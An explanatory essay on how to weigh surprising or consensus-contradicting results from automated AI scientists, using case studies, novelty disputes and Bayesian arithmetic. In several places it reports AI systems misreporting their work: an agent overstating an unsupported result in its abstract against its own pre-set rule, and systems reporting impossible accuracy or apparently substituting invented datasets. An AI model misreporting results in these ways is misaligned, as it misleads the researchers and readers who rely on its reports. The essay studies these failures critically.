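# Judging surprising findings from automated AI scientists

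## Automated AI scientists and what makes their surprising results hard to judge

An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several stages of research itself, such as choosing a hypothesis, testing it and writing up the result. Most current ones consist of one or more large language models (programs trained to predict text) with access to tools such as web search, a computer for running code and, occasionally, laboratory equipment. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* introduces several, including Carl, from the company Autoscience Institute; Robin and Kosmos, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse; and The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The idea is older than language models. In the 2000s, a robot called Adam was already testing its own hypotheses about yeast genes, but the newer systems move between fields far more easily and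 cost much less to run.

Some results from automated AI scientists contradict what specialists believe. Readers then have to judge whether such a result is a discovery or a confidently stated mistake, often without being able to follow the work in detail.

### One run, from question to manuscript

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) reported five consecutive runs of an AI scientist, including those that produced little. The last run went as follows.

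A person approved about 7,300 words of instructions, opened a terminal, and did nothing more. The instructions named no topic but hinted at societal problems that open data could help with. An agent (a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools) wrote down 17 candidate questions. Three were the first it came up with. To find the rest, it listed recent technologies and looked for fields outside computer science where they might make a new kind of judgment possible. It discarded questions whose answers followed from definitions, that earlier work had covered, or that no public data could settle. It scored the remaining questions and sent the top five to a different model for criticism, which cost about two dollars.

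After an hour, the agent had chosen to test whether embeddings help to match wetlands with similar water patterns when added to ordinary data on terrain and surface water. An embedding here is a list of numbers that an AI model produces to summarise satellite images of a place. The agent dropped the runner-up, a question about whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it could not get the software. It then fixed a plan, ran the analysis on a laptop and finished a draft after just under 12 hours of work.

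A reviewer from another model family then re-ran the study from its records. The numbers came out exactly as reported, but they didn't support the draft's main claim. In the planned control tests, scrambled embeddings changed the result about as much as the real ones did. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for how to qualify the claim in such a case, but it didn't follow the rule in the draft's abstract and presented the improvement anyway. In the revised paper, the main result became that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

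People usually still decide where an AI scientist looks and which of its results to show. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the user names a subfield of machine learning, and The AI Scientist generates ideas within it, runs the experiments, writes the manuscript and reviews it. For a test at a 2025 conference workshop, the team filtered the output by hand at each stage and submitted three manuscripts. One received an average score of 6.33 from the human reviewers, above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Yamada and colleagues point out that without the filtering, the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but the success rate of one in three applies only to hand-picked papers, and the rate for everything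 the system wrote is presumably lower.

Fujimura filtered nothing and let the agent choose the question, but a person still chose the area, which strongly affected the questions the agent proposed. During development, one sentence about societal problems was added to the instructions. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidate questions concerned such problems, compared with none in the run before. People do even more in laboratory science. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the best-known AI hypotheses that later held up in the laboratory and found that humans had picked the problem and carried out the physical experiments in every case. Readers often cannot tell how much selection took place, because about a third of the 24 systems examined in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) did not disclose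 how their results were selected.

### Strong and weak consensus

A consensus-contradicting finding is a result that, if true, shows that most specialists in the field are wrong about something. The term is narrower than "surprising". On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof astonished people because of its timing, but it did not contradict what they believed about the mathematics, since Riemann had thought the statement very probable. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at dinner the evening before had asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off.

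How worrying it is when an AI scientist contradicts a consensus depends on the evidence behind that consensus. The consensus on the charge of the electron is strong because many laboratories have measured it with different instruments and methods, and their results agree. If an AI scientist reports a clearly different value, a bug in the AI scientist is much more likely than all those measurements being wrong in the same direction by about the same amount.

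A weak consensus is a belief that specialists hold because nobody has disproved it. Many mathematical conjectures are like this. People have looked for counterexamples and found none, but that is evidence only about the places where they looked. The Mertens conjecture in number theory had held for every number anyone had tried when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. AI systems have begun to disprove such beliefs too. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. A machine that searches for longer than people did, and in places they did not, might well overturn a weak consensus, but it has no similar advantage against a belief supported by a thousand good measurements.

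Readers can easily mistake one kind for the other, because many people can believe a result that few have checked. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, give the example of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory. It appeared in 2010 and researchers used it widely, but thirteen years later someone found a gap in the proof. A new proof has since shown that the lemma is correct, but until then the field had relied on one faulty argument.

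### The two errors and what they cost

A person who judges such a finding can go wrong by accepting a false one or by dismissing a true one.

Accepting a false finding mostly harms the people who rely on it, such as researchers who spend a year extending it or patients who get the wrong treatment. Automated research adds a way for the error to spread. Ding and colleagues warn that a fabricated result needs to get past an automated reviewer only once to enter a store of knowledge that later runs treat as established.

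Dismissing a true finding is harder to notice than accepting a false one, because it causes no visible failure. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a proof, with a gap, that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. It ran to 500 pages, and mathematicians mostly ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel settled the matter in 1824 with a six-page proof. The field went without a largely correct answer for 25 years, apparently in part because it was long and unpleasant to read, as machine-written results often are.

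A little arithmetic helps here. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is true, given everything known about it. Let *A* be the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *D* the cost of dismissing it if it is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *D*, which is the same as

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *D*).

If a hospital is considering a change of treatment, and a false acceptance would do nine times as much damage as a false dismissal, it should wait until *p* is above 0.9. For a research group deciding only whether to spend a week on a follow-up, a false dismissal is the worse error, so the group might reasonably start at 0.1. The two can agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about what to do. Either could also check further before deciding, but that requires someone to do the work.

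### How machine claims differ from human ones

Automated AI scientists can produce claims so cheaply that people struggle to check them all. Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of ordinary commercial agents a field or topic and told them to make progress and not stop. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts, and 8 proposed programs of experiments. At three working days per item, a proper check would take one person about 160 working days. The researchers found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked, which is encouraging, but most of the checking remained.

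A success is also weaker evidence when a system can easily run many tests. Suppose a system tests effects that do not exist, using the common rule that counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce it 5% of the time. After 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After 100, it is over 99%. A manuscript that mentions only the test that worked looks the same as one about a single well-planned test. Human researchers also report selectively, but few of them can run a hundred analyses overnight. Even when every attempt is reported, the share of useful results can be low. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a screening of 700 problems posed by Erdős, in which an AI system flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders checked 200 of those and found 63 correct and 13 meaningful.

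Language models write fluently whether or not the work behind the text is any good, and Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that this fluency makes unsupported output harder to detect. Undark describes a test in which Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues added noise to a dataset to make near-perfect accuracy impossible. A later version of The AI Scientist still reported 95% accuracy, and sometimes 100%. Both this system and another, Agent Laboratory, seem at times to have invented a dataset while naming the original one in the final report. Newer systems may well do this less, but someone who read only the report had no way to see it.

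Human authors can lose their reputation by publishing nonsense, but an AI agent has no reputation to lose. Journals and conferences assume that the author checked the work first and will answer for it, which may not be true of a paper that no person has read closely. Some models do recommend a check, though they face no consequences if nobody does one. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis and recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose relying on a measured error rate instead of reputation. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that agents accept, publish the error rate, and repeat this whenever the model changes. This seems sensible for routine work, but it is less clear how much an error rate from routine claims would reveal about the rare claim that overturns a field.

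Finally, there may be nobody who understands the result. Alpöge released his proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no paper to explain it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the verification used several separate checking programs. So the theorem is true. But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), says "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that mathematics has therefore gained little so far. They are disputing the proof's value, so one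 can agree with them without doubting the theorem. The problem is worse in fields that have no proof checker, because a person's understanding is often the main check there.

### The ladder of checks

Ding and colleagues rank the available checks on a ladder of eight rungs, based on whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it would be for a system to pass without being right.

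| Rung | Check | Claims that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof that a program verifies | Theorems, including disproofs of conjectures |
| 2 | Executable test | "This code works"; "this equation predicts data held back from the fit" |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | "This film conducts well"; "this molecule binds to that protein" |
| 4 | Tracing statements to their sources | Summaries of the literature |
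| 5 | Score from a trained model or a stand-in measure | Results that a system improves against its own metric |
| 6 | Judgment of human experts | Interpretation, novelty, importance |
| 7 | Agreement among agents, activity logs | Conclusions that a group of agents reaches together |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | Anything at all |

A formal proof is one in which a computer has checked every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the four-color theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have one. Formal proof is the safest rung on the ladder, provided that the statement the computer checked is the same as the one announced. But it is available only for mathematics and for reasoning that someone has turned into mathematics. It cannot establish that a drug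 works, for example, so the third rung is the highest that applies to claims about the physical world.

Human experts rank low on the ladder because it ranks checks by how easily they can be fooled, and experts can be fooled. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in a manuscript. Expert judgment is also part of the upper rungs, since somebody has to decide whether the right test was run. Most fully automated systems get their feedback from the bottom of the ladder. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer matches past conference decisions about as well as human reviewers match one another, but those decisions are themselves opinions.

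A paper usually contains claims on several rungs. In the wetlands study, a re-run confirmed the numbers, which puts them on the second rung. The study did not test the separate claim that the method would help people who manage real wetlands. Ding and colleagues see a recurring failure in which the best-checked part of a paper makes the parts that nobody checked seem more credible. Claims that a result is new or important rarely get above the rung of expert judgment. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that computers could verify new theorems completely, while experts would go on disagreeing about what was "novel" or "useful" and non-experts would struggle to tell who was right.

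### Three approaches to compare

Most people who meet a surprising claim have no formal proof of it and little time. The quickest way for them to judge it is by surface traits, meaning features of a claim or its author that are visible without checking the substance, such as style, credentials, tone or venue. This takes minutes, but fluent text does the most harm when people judge this way.

Replication means collecting new data to test the same claim, ideally by people independent of the first team. It is the natural test for findings about the physical world, where it can take months and require a laboratory, but it doesn't help check a theorem.

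In adversarial review, the reviewer's task is to show that the claim is wrong. This needs no new data, and the reviewer can challenge the reasoning as well as the numbers. The reviewer in Fujimura's last run was given a less adversarial task, but still took only 73 minutes to find the controls that the abstract did not account for.

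## Stating exactly what is claimed and whether it is new

Nobody can properly replicate or challenge a finding until someone has written down what it is. Press releases and headlines tend to combine several claims, and the evidence may support only one of them. The first step is therefore to rewrite the announcement as separate claims.

The observation is what the AI scientist or an instrument recorded, such as a measured value or a pattern in some data. The interpretation is what the observation is taken to mean, such as that a gene has a certain function. The claim of novelty is that nobody knew this before. An observation can be correct while its interpretation is wrong, and both can be correct but already known for decades. Looking at the data again tests the observation, but only a search of what people already know can test the novelty.

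The rewrite needs two more sentences. The first states which accepted belief would have to be false if the interpretation were true, which helps to decide how much evidence to ask for. If there is no such belief, the finding does not contradict a consensus, even if people find it exciting. The second describes a result that would count against the claim. If nobody can think of one, the claim cannot be tested yet.

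### Anthropic's enzyme system

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. Some coverage went further. A press report excerpted in SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026) described enzymes that "work in a new way", and the headline of Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* suggested that the system could rewrite the future of gene editing.

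Anthropic's scientists gave the agents one goal, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use such enzymes to defend themselves against viruses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed it, and that the agents opened new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside them, and filed 19 reports for people to read. The preprint lists 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, which Anthropic's announcement gave as roughly 950 agents and 21 hours.

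*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports a system called ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases) in jumbo phages, which are viruses with unusually large genomes that infect bacteria. ART consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and an array in which a short repeat recurs 3 to 21 times, in units of about 200 DNA letters. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind modern gene editing, in which an array stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target. An agent found ART while following a side path, when it was reading raw DNA next to this unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system looked similar, and went through earlier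 papers.

The observation is well supported. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one *Staphylococcus* phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they presumably have a function.

The interpretation has much less support. Yoon and colleagues don't know what ART does for the phage, and they have not shown that the enzyme is active. The comparison with CRISPR rests on the layout alone. This annoyed some biologists. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, the biologist Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chair and CEO of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed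 it. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), similarly said that the results neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain the mechanism.

Anthropic would presumably point out that CRISPR also began as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. But researchers described those repeats in 1987, and nobody showed experimentally that they belonged to an immune system until 2007. Nobody keeps a list of the odd repeats that led nowhere, so the example doesn't show how often such a finding turns out to matter.

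| Part | As the headlines had it | What the evidence supported | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Claude found new enzymes | A known enzyme in jumbo phages sits beside a partner gene and an array of repeats, which gives rise to short RNAs | New sequencing of the same phages that shows no array |
| Interpretation | The enzymes work in a new way and could edit genes | The short RNAs may direct the enzyme | An inactive enzyme, or one that does not use these RNAs |
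| Novelty | Nobody had noticed the system | Anthropic knows of no publication that describes it | An earlier publication, or dated unpublished work |

The table has no row for an overturned belief because ART doesn't overturn one. Biologists already expected phages to contain undescribed systems. The finding is interesting, but a reader can accept the claims in the middle column on fairly ordinary evidence.

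### Who had seen the pattern before

Other researchers soon challenged the claim of novelty. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that he first found them in jumbo phages in 2022 and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many people in the field knew about these systems. In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said that the overlap extended beyond similar protein families to the same genes in the same viruses.

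Mestre had also used Claude heavily for this research, discussing unpublished work with it and connecting it to parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack. He worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic denied this and said that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. It also said it knew of no published work describing ART. Mestre says he can't tell whether Claude drew on his research, and he does not accuse Anthropic of taking it deliberately, but he has stopped using Claude.

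Much of this dispute is about the word "new". Several people could have known about the pattern even if nobody had published it. Anthropic's statement is about publication, while Mestre's is about knowledge. Outsiders cannot compare the two bodies of work while Mestre's remains unpublished.

Whether anything leaked is a separate question. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and they attribute this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That makes an independent discovery quite plausible, and no evidence of a leak has appeared. But a transcript covers only the run itself, so it can't rule out that something in the training data had made the model more likely to look there.

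Mestre's earlier sighting doesn't cast doubt on the array itself, whether or not Claude worked independently. If it did, the earlier sighting supports the observation, because two groups found the same thing separately. If it did not, the two sightings count as one, and the case is much weaker evidence that an AI scientist can make such finds.

Announcements about AI scientists often also make a claim about who did the work. Anthropic wrote that its scientists' involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". The preprint describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Mestre objects that even the first phase relied a lot on people, since the brief already pointed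 to reverse transcriptases and experts had prepared the dataset. He would call the result AI-assisted research even if Claude never used his work. Who did the work matters for assigning credit and for estimating what AI scientists can do alone, but not for judging whether ART exists.

### Predicted functions for 450 enzymes

Anthropic admitted that it did not know what its enzyme did, whereas an earlier machine-learning paper proposed functions for hundreds of enzymes. Kim and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on a dataset of 22 million enzymes and used it to predict the functions of about 450 enzymes whose functions were thought to be unknown. They tested three of these, picked at random, in the laboratory and reported in *Nature Communications* that all three predictions were correct. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*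 (Thomas, 2025) describes what happened when a specialist read the paper.

The specialist was the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, who had studied one of the three tested genes, *yciO*, more than a decade earlier. The model had given it the same function as a related gene, *TsaC*. She knew from her own experiments that the bacterium *E. coli* needs *TsaC* to survive even when it also has *yciO*, and even when it makes far more of the *yciO* protein than usual, so *yciO* can't be doing the same job. Kim and colleagues may well have measured the activity of *yciO* correctly, but it was more than 10,000 times weaker than that of *TsaC*, and their interpretation of it was wrong.

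De Crécy-Lagard and her colleagues then went through the other predictions:

| Result of the check | Number of predictions |
|---|---|
| Function already listed in UniProt, the database behind the training data | 135 |
| Same very specific function assigned again and again, up to 12 times | 148 |
| All predictions presented as new | about 450 |

The first two groups make up 283 predictions, or about 63% of the total. The predictions in the first group are not new, and those in the second are biologically implausible because one bacterium has little use for a dozen genes that all do the same narrow job. Models can default to common labels from their training data when they lack better evidence.

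Some of the remaining predictions were wrong too. The model predicted that the gene *yjhQ* makes mycothiol, but *E. coli* does not produce mycothiol. It predicted that *yrhB* makes a compound that researchers had already attributed to another enzyme, QueD. Bacteria with a defective QueD can't make that compound, so *yrhB* evidently doesn't make it.

Writing down the accepted belief would have exposed the mycothiol error without any new experiment. The prediction implies that *E. coli* makes mycothiol, and microbiologists believe that it does not. Doing this 450 times is tedious, but three laboratory tests were a poor substitute, because even if only half of the predictions had been right, three random picks would all have succeeded one time in eight.

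De Crécy-Lagard and her colleagues also make a more basic objection, that a model trained on labelled examples can only assign labels it has seen. It can assign known functions to more enzymes, but not a function that nobody has described, so a claim that such a model discovered a truly unknown function fails regardless of the data. The objection doesn't apply directly to language models, which can at least express a new hypothesis.

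Thomas points out that readers viewed the original paper 22,000 times, while the preprint correcting it got only a fraction of that attention. Someone who comes across a striking result is therefore more likely to have seen the claim than the correction.

### What AM discovered

AM (Automated Mathematician), a much simpler program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, raised the question of how much of a discovery lies in the human description of the output. It started with about 115 elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb. AM used the rules to modify concepts, find examples of them and estimate how interesting they were, and it kept working on whatever scored highest. Lenat reported that it had arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

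AM had a concept of divisors, and one of its rules was to look at extreme cases, which led it to numbers with very few divisors. Its observation was a short piece of code that picked out the numbers with exactly two divisors (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). Lenat recognised these as the primes and knew that mathematicians had cared about them for over two thousand years. AM had a score for how interesting the concept was, but it had none of that knowledge and never proved anything about the primes.

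In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna accepted that AM's performance was impressive but argued that the techniques behind it were obscure. Lenat had described the rules in general English, which in places did not match the details he gave of the actual program. Some steps that sounded like general reasoning, including on the route to the natural numbers, seemed to depend on special-purpose code. A reader therefore could not tell how much AM had found and how much Lenat had built in. Ritchie and Hanna disputed the interpretation that AM's rules amounted to a general method of discovery, but they did not dispute its output.

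Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded part of this the same year in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language whose basic operations are close to those of elementary mathematics. A small random change to such a program therefore had a good chance of producing something a mathematician would find meaningful. Much of AM's success came from Lenat's choice of Lisp, which he made before AM ran.

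AM singled out numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat did not recognise the idea, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had already studied such numbers in 1915.

Today's AI scientists write their own descriptions, so the human contribution is harder to spot than it was with AM. One way to estimate it is to show the raw output to a specialist who has not read the announcement and ask what the output is. If the specialist sees a repeat array of unknown purpose, the claim of "a new way to edit genes" did not come from the raw output.

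### Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's site, "open" means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that solved the problems, some of them decades old.

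A few days earlier, Sébastien Bubeck, also at OpenAI, had accurately written that GPT-5 dealt with problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it about 20 years before. So people at the company knew what the model had done, and the false claim of novelty seems to have been introduced as the story was retold. That claim lasted only until Bloom, who kept the list, read the later post. It was still true that GPT-5 had found existing solutions, and this was useful because Bloom had not known about those papers.

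AI has since settled problems that were still open, including an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May 2026. A single run can also produce both new and old results. When Google DeepMind screened 700 Erdős problems, eight of the 13 meaningful solutions were already in the literature, and the other five seemed to be new.

### Checking whether a finding is new

Nobody can prove that a result is new, only that a search found no earlier version. How strongly such a search supports a claim of novelty depends on where people looked and how thoroughly.

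1. Search for the thing itself as well as its name. Someone who searched for "array-associated reverse transcriptases" would never have found "jumbotrons". Gene identifiers, DNA sequences, formulas and numerical values stay the same when two groups choose different names. For the 450 enzymes, looking up each gene in UniProt would have turned up the 135 known functions.

2. Search old papers and neighbouring fields, preferably with a different AI model from the one that made the claim. Language models are good at this, as GPT-5 showed. It is better to ask the model for the closest earlier work than to ask whether the result is new, because a list of papers can be checked and a "yes" can't. Keep a record of the searches so that others can see the gaps.

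3. Ask a few people who work on exactly this object whether they have seen it, including in unpublished work. General eminence is less useful here. Anthropic's announcement quoted Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, who called the finding "genuinely intriguing". That is a judgment of interest, and it doesn't settle whether someone in Copenhagen had a draft about the same genes.

4. If somebody claims to have found it first, ask for dated files, such as drafts, analyses or messages. A neutral specialist could compare them with the new result in confidence. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, according to Recul, so there should be something to compare.

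5. List the routes by which the answer could have reached the system: its training data, web searches during the run, connected accounts, conversations with users, and the people who wrote the instructions. Then ask the developer about each of them. Anthropic's denial dealt with training on user transcripts and with its biologists' access to them, which were the routes that Mestre's complaint made most pressing. Test data that leaks into an experiment is a different problem, and one looks for it in the code and data.

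6. If possible, run the search again with a model whose training ended before the earlier work existed, and without web access or connected accounts. If that model finds the same thing from the same brief, a leak of the earlier work into the model cannot be the explanation. A failure would show less, since an older model may simply be worse at the task. Usually only the developer can do this test.

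A claim of novelty should be no wider than the search behind it. Others can check the statement "We found no publication that describes this array", and one old paper is enough to refute it. It also helps to say which results are rediscoveries, as the Kosmos paper does for three of the system's seven main findings.

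## Setting a starting probability

Two people can agree on what an AI scientist claims and what its experiment found but disagree about whether to believe the claim, because one of them thought it far less likely to begin with. The starting probability, or prior, is an estimate, based on similar claims, of how likely a claim is to be true before anyone looks at its own evidence. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the evidence.

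### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The evidence comes in through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

later odds = earlier odds × likelihood ratio.

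Suppose that 1% of the hypotheses an AI scientist tests are true. Its test has 80% power, meaning it detects a real effect 80% of the time, and a false-positive rate of 5%. A positive result is therefore 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. This raises the odds that the hypothesis is true from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of about 14%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 hypotheses, 100 are true and 80 of those test positive, but so do 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 80 of the 575 positive results are correct.

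Each further independent positive result multiplies the odds by 16 again:

| Independent positive results | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 16 : 99 | 14% |
| 2 | 256 : 99 | 72% |
| 3 | 4,096 : 99 | 98% |

The multiplication is valid only if a mistake that produced the first result would not also produce the second. If an agent runs the same faulty code on a new sample, it will probably succeed again whether or not the claim is true, so the second success adds almost no evidence. Mathematical papers can share a mistake in a similar way. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in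 one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, so the three were not independent evidence.

David Hume argued similarly in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. In terms of odds, a reported claim is more likely true than false when false reports of it are rarer than true ones. In the example above, true positives make up 0.8% of all tests and false alarms nearly 5%, so one positive result isn't enough. The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized, follows from the same arithmetic. A claim that starts at one in a million needs a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach even odds.

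Extraordinary evidence can still be easy to obtain. Richard Price, who published Bayes's work after his death, answered Hume with the example of a lottery. Any particular winning number is extremely improbable beforehand, but readers are right to believe a newspaper that prints it, because a misprint would hardly ever produce that number. Some AI results are like this. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, which he had found using Claude. Anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample quickly, and a wrong one would fail, so the probability a reader started with hardly matters.

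### When an agent reports only its best attempt

Now suppose the agent tries 20 independent analyses of the same claim and reports the best. If the claim is false, there is still a 64% chance that at least one analysis gives a false positive. If the claim is true, at least one success is almost certain. The reported success is therefore only about 1.6 times (1 / 0.64) as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, compared with 16 times for a single planned test. It raises a starting probability of 1% to about 1.6%.

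Hiding the other attempts misleads readers. If the effect were real and each analysis had 80% power, about 16 of the 20 should be positive, compared with about one if it were not. A report of one success and 19 failures would therefore be overwhelming evidence against the claim, even though it includes the same positive result. Readers who know the number of attempts can also correct for it, or use measures such as e-values, which allow for repeated looks at the data.

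Analyses of the same dataset overlap, so 20 of them produce a false positive less often than the 64% expected if they were independent. But an agent can run far more than 20. After 100 independent attempts, the likelihood ratio is 1.006, so a reported success provides essentially no information.

### Ioannidis's formula

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same reasoning to whole fields of research. Let *R* be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that a field tests, *α* the false-positive rate, and *β* the chance of missing a real effect, so that power is 1 − *β*. The share of positive findings that are true is then

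(1 − *β*)*R* / [(1 − *β*)*R* + *α*].

With *R* = 1/99 and the numbers used above, this gives 14% again. Ioannidis then added a term for bias, *u*. This is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for example because they changed the analysis until something worked. The formula becomes

(1 − *β* + *uβ*)*R* / [(1 − *β* + *uβ*)*R* + *α* + *u*(1 − *α*)].

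A bias (*u*) of 10% lowers the 14% probability to about 5%. For an AI scientist, *u* would also have to cover bugs and invented datasets, which a 5% false-positive rate doesn't include.

Ioannidis's example is a search through 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, of which perhaps ten are real. With 60% power, a variant that just reaches significance has a 12 in 10,000 probability of being a real link, and with 10% bias this falls to 4.4 in 10,000. He estimated that a positive result from a good randomised trial has about an 85% chance of being true if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand. For exploratory studies of disease in populations, with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, he estimated that chance at about 20%, even with high power.

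Ioannidis's critics mostly accepted that starting probabilities matter but objected to how he had used them. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, pointed out that he treated all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.) Ioannidis (2007) replied that his formula accepts any significance threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05.

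Their objection to the bias term is more serious. However small *α* and *β* become, the likelihood ratio in the second formula can't exceed 1/*u*, so at 10% bias a study can raise the odds at most tenfold. Goodman and Greenland noticed that only the designs Ioannidis had started at 50% or higher ended at 50% or higher. In their view, he had assumed that no study can be convincing rather than proved that most findings are false. Ioannidis denied this, citing the range in his examples from 0.1% to 85%, but that doesn't really answer them, because the 85% belongs to a trial that started at 50%.

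For a single AI scientist, though, the cap seems about right. If a bug turns one in ten of its negative results positive, a p-value of one in a billion mostly shows that chance is not the explanation, but the bug still could be. The objection is stronger when separate teams test the claim with their own code, since they are unlikely to share the bug.

Ioannidis calculated that a positive finding from one team is less likely to be true in a popular field, where many teams test the same question. Goodman and Greenland replied that more studies produce more false positives in total, but don't make a larger share of positive findings false. Which view applies depends on whether the reader sees every team's result. If ten teams test a question and the reader hears only about the one success, it's like being shown only the best of 20 analyses. The number of teams doesn't make a finding less credible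 to a reader who sees all ten results.

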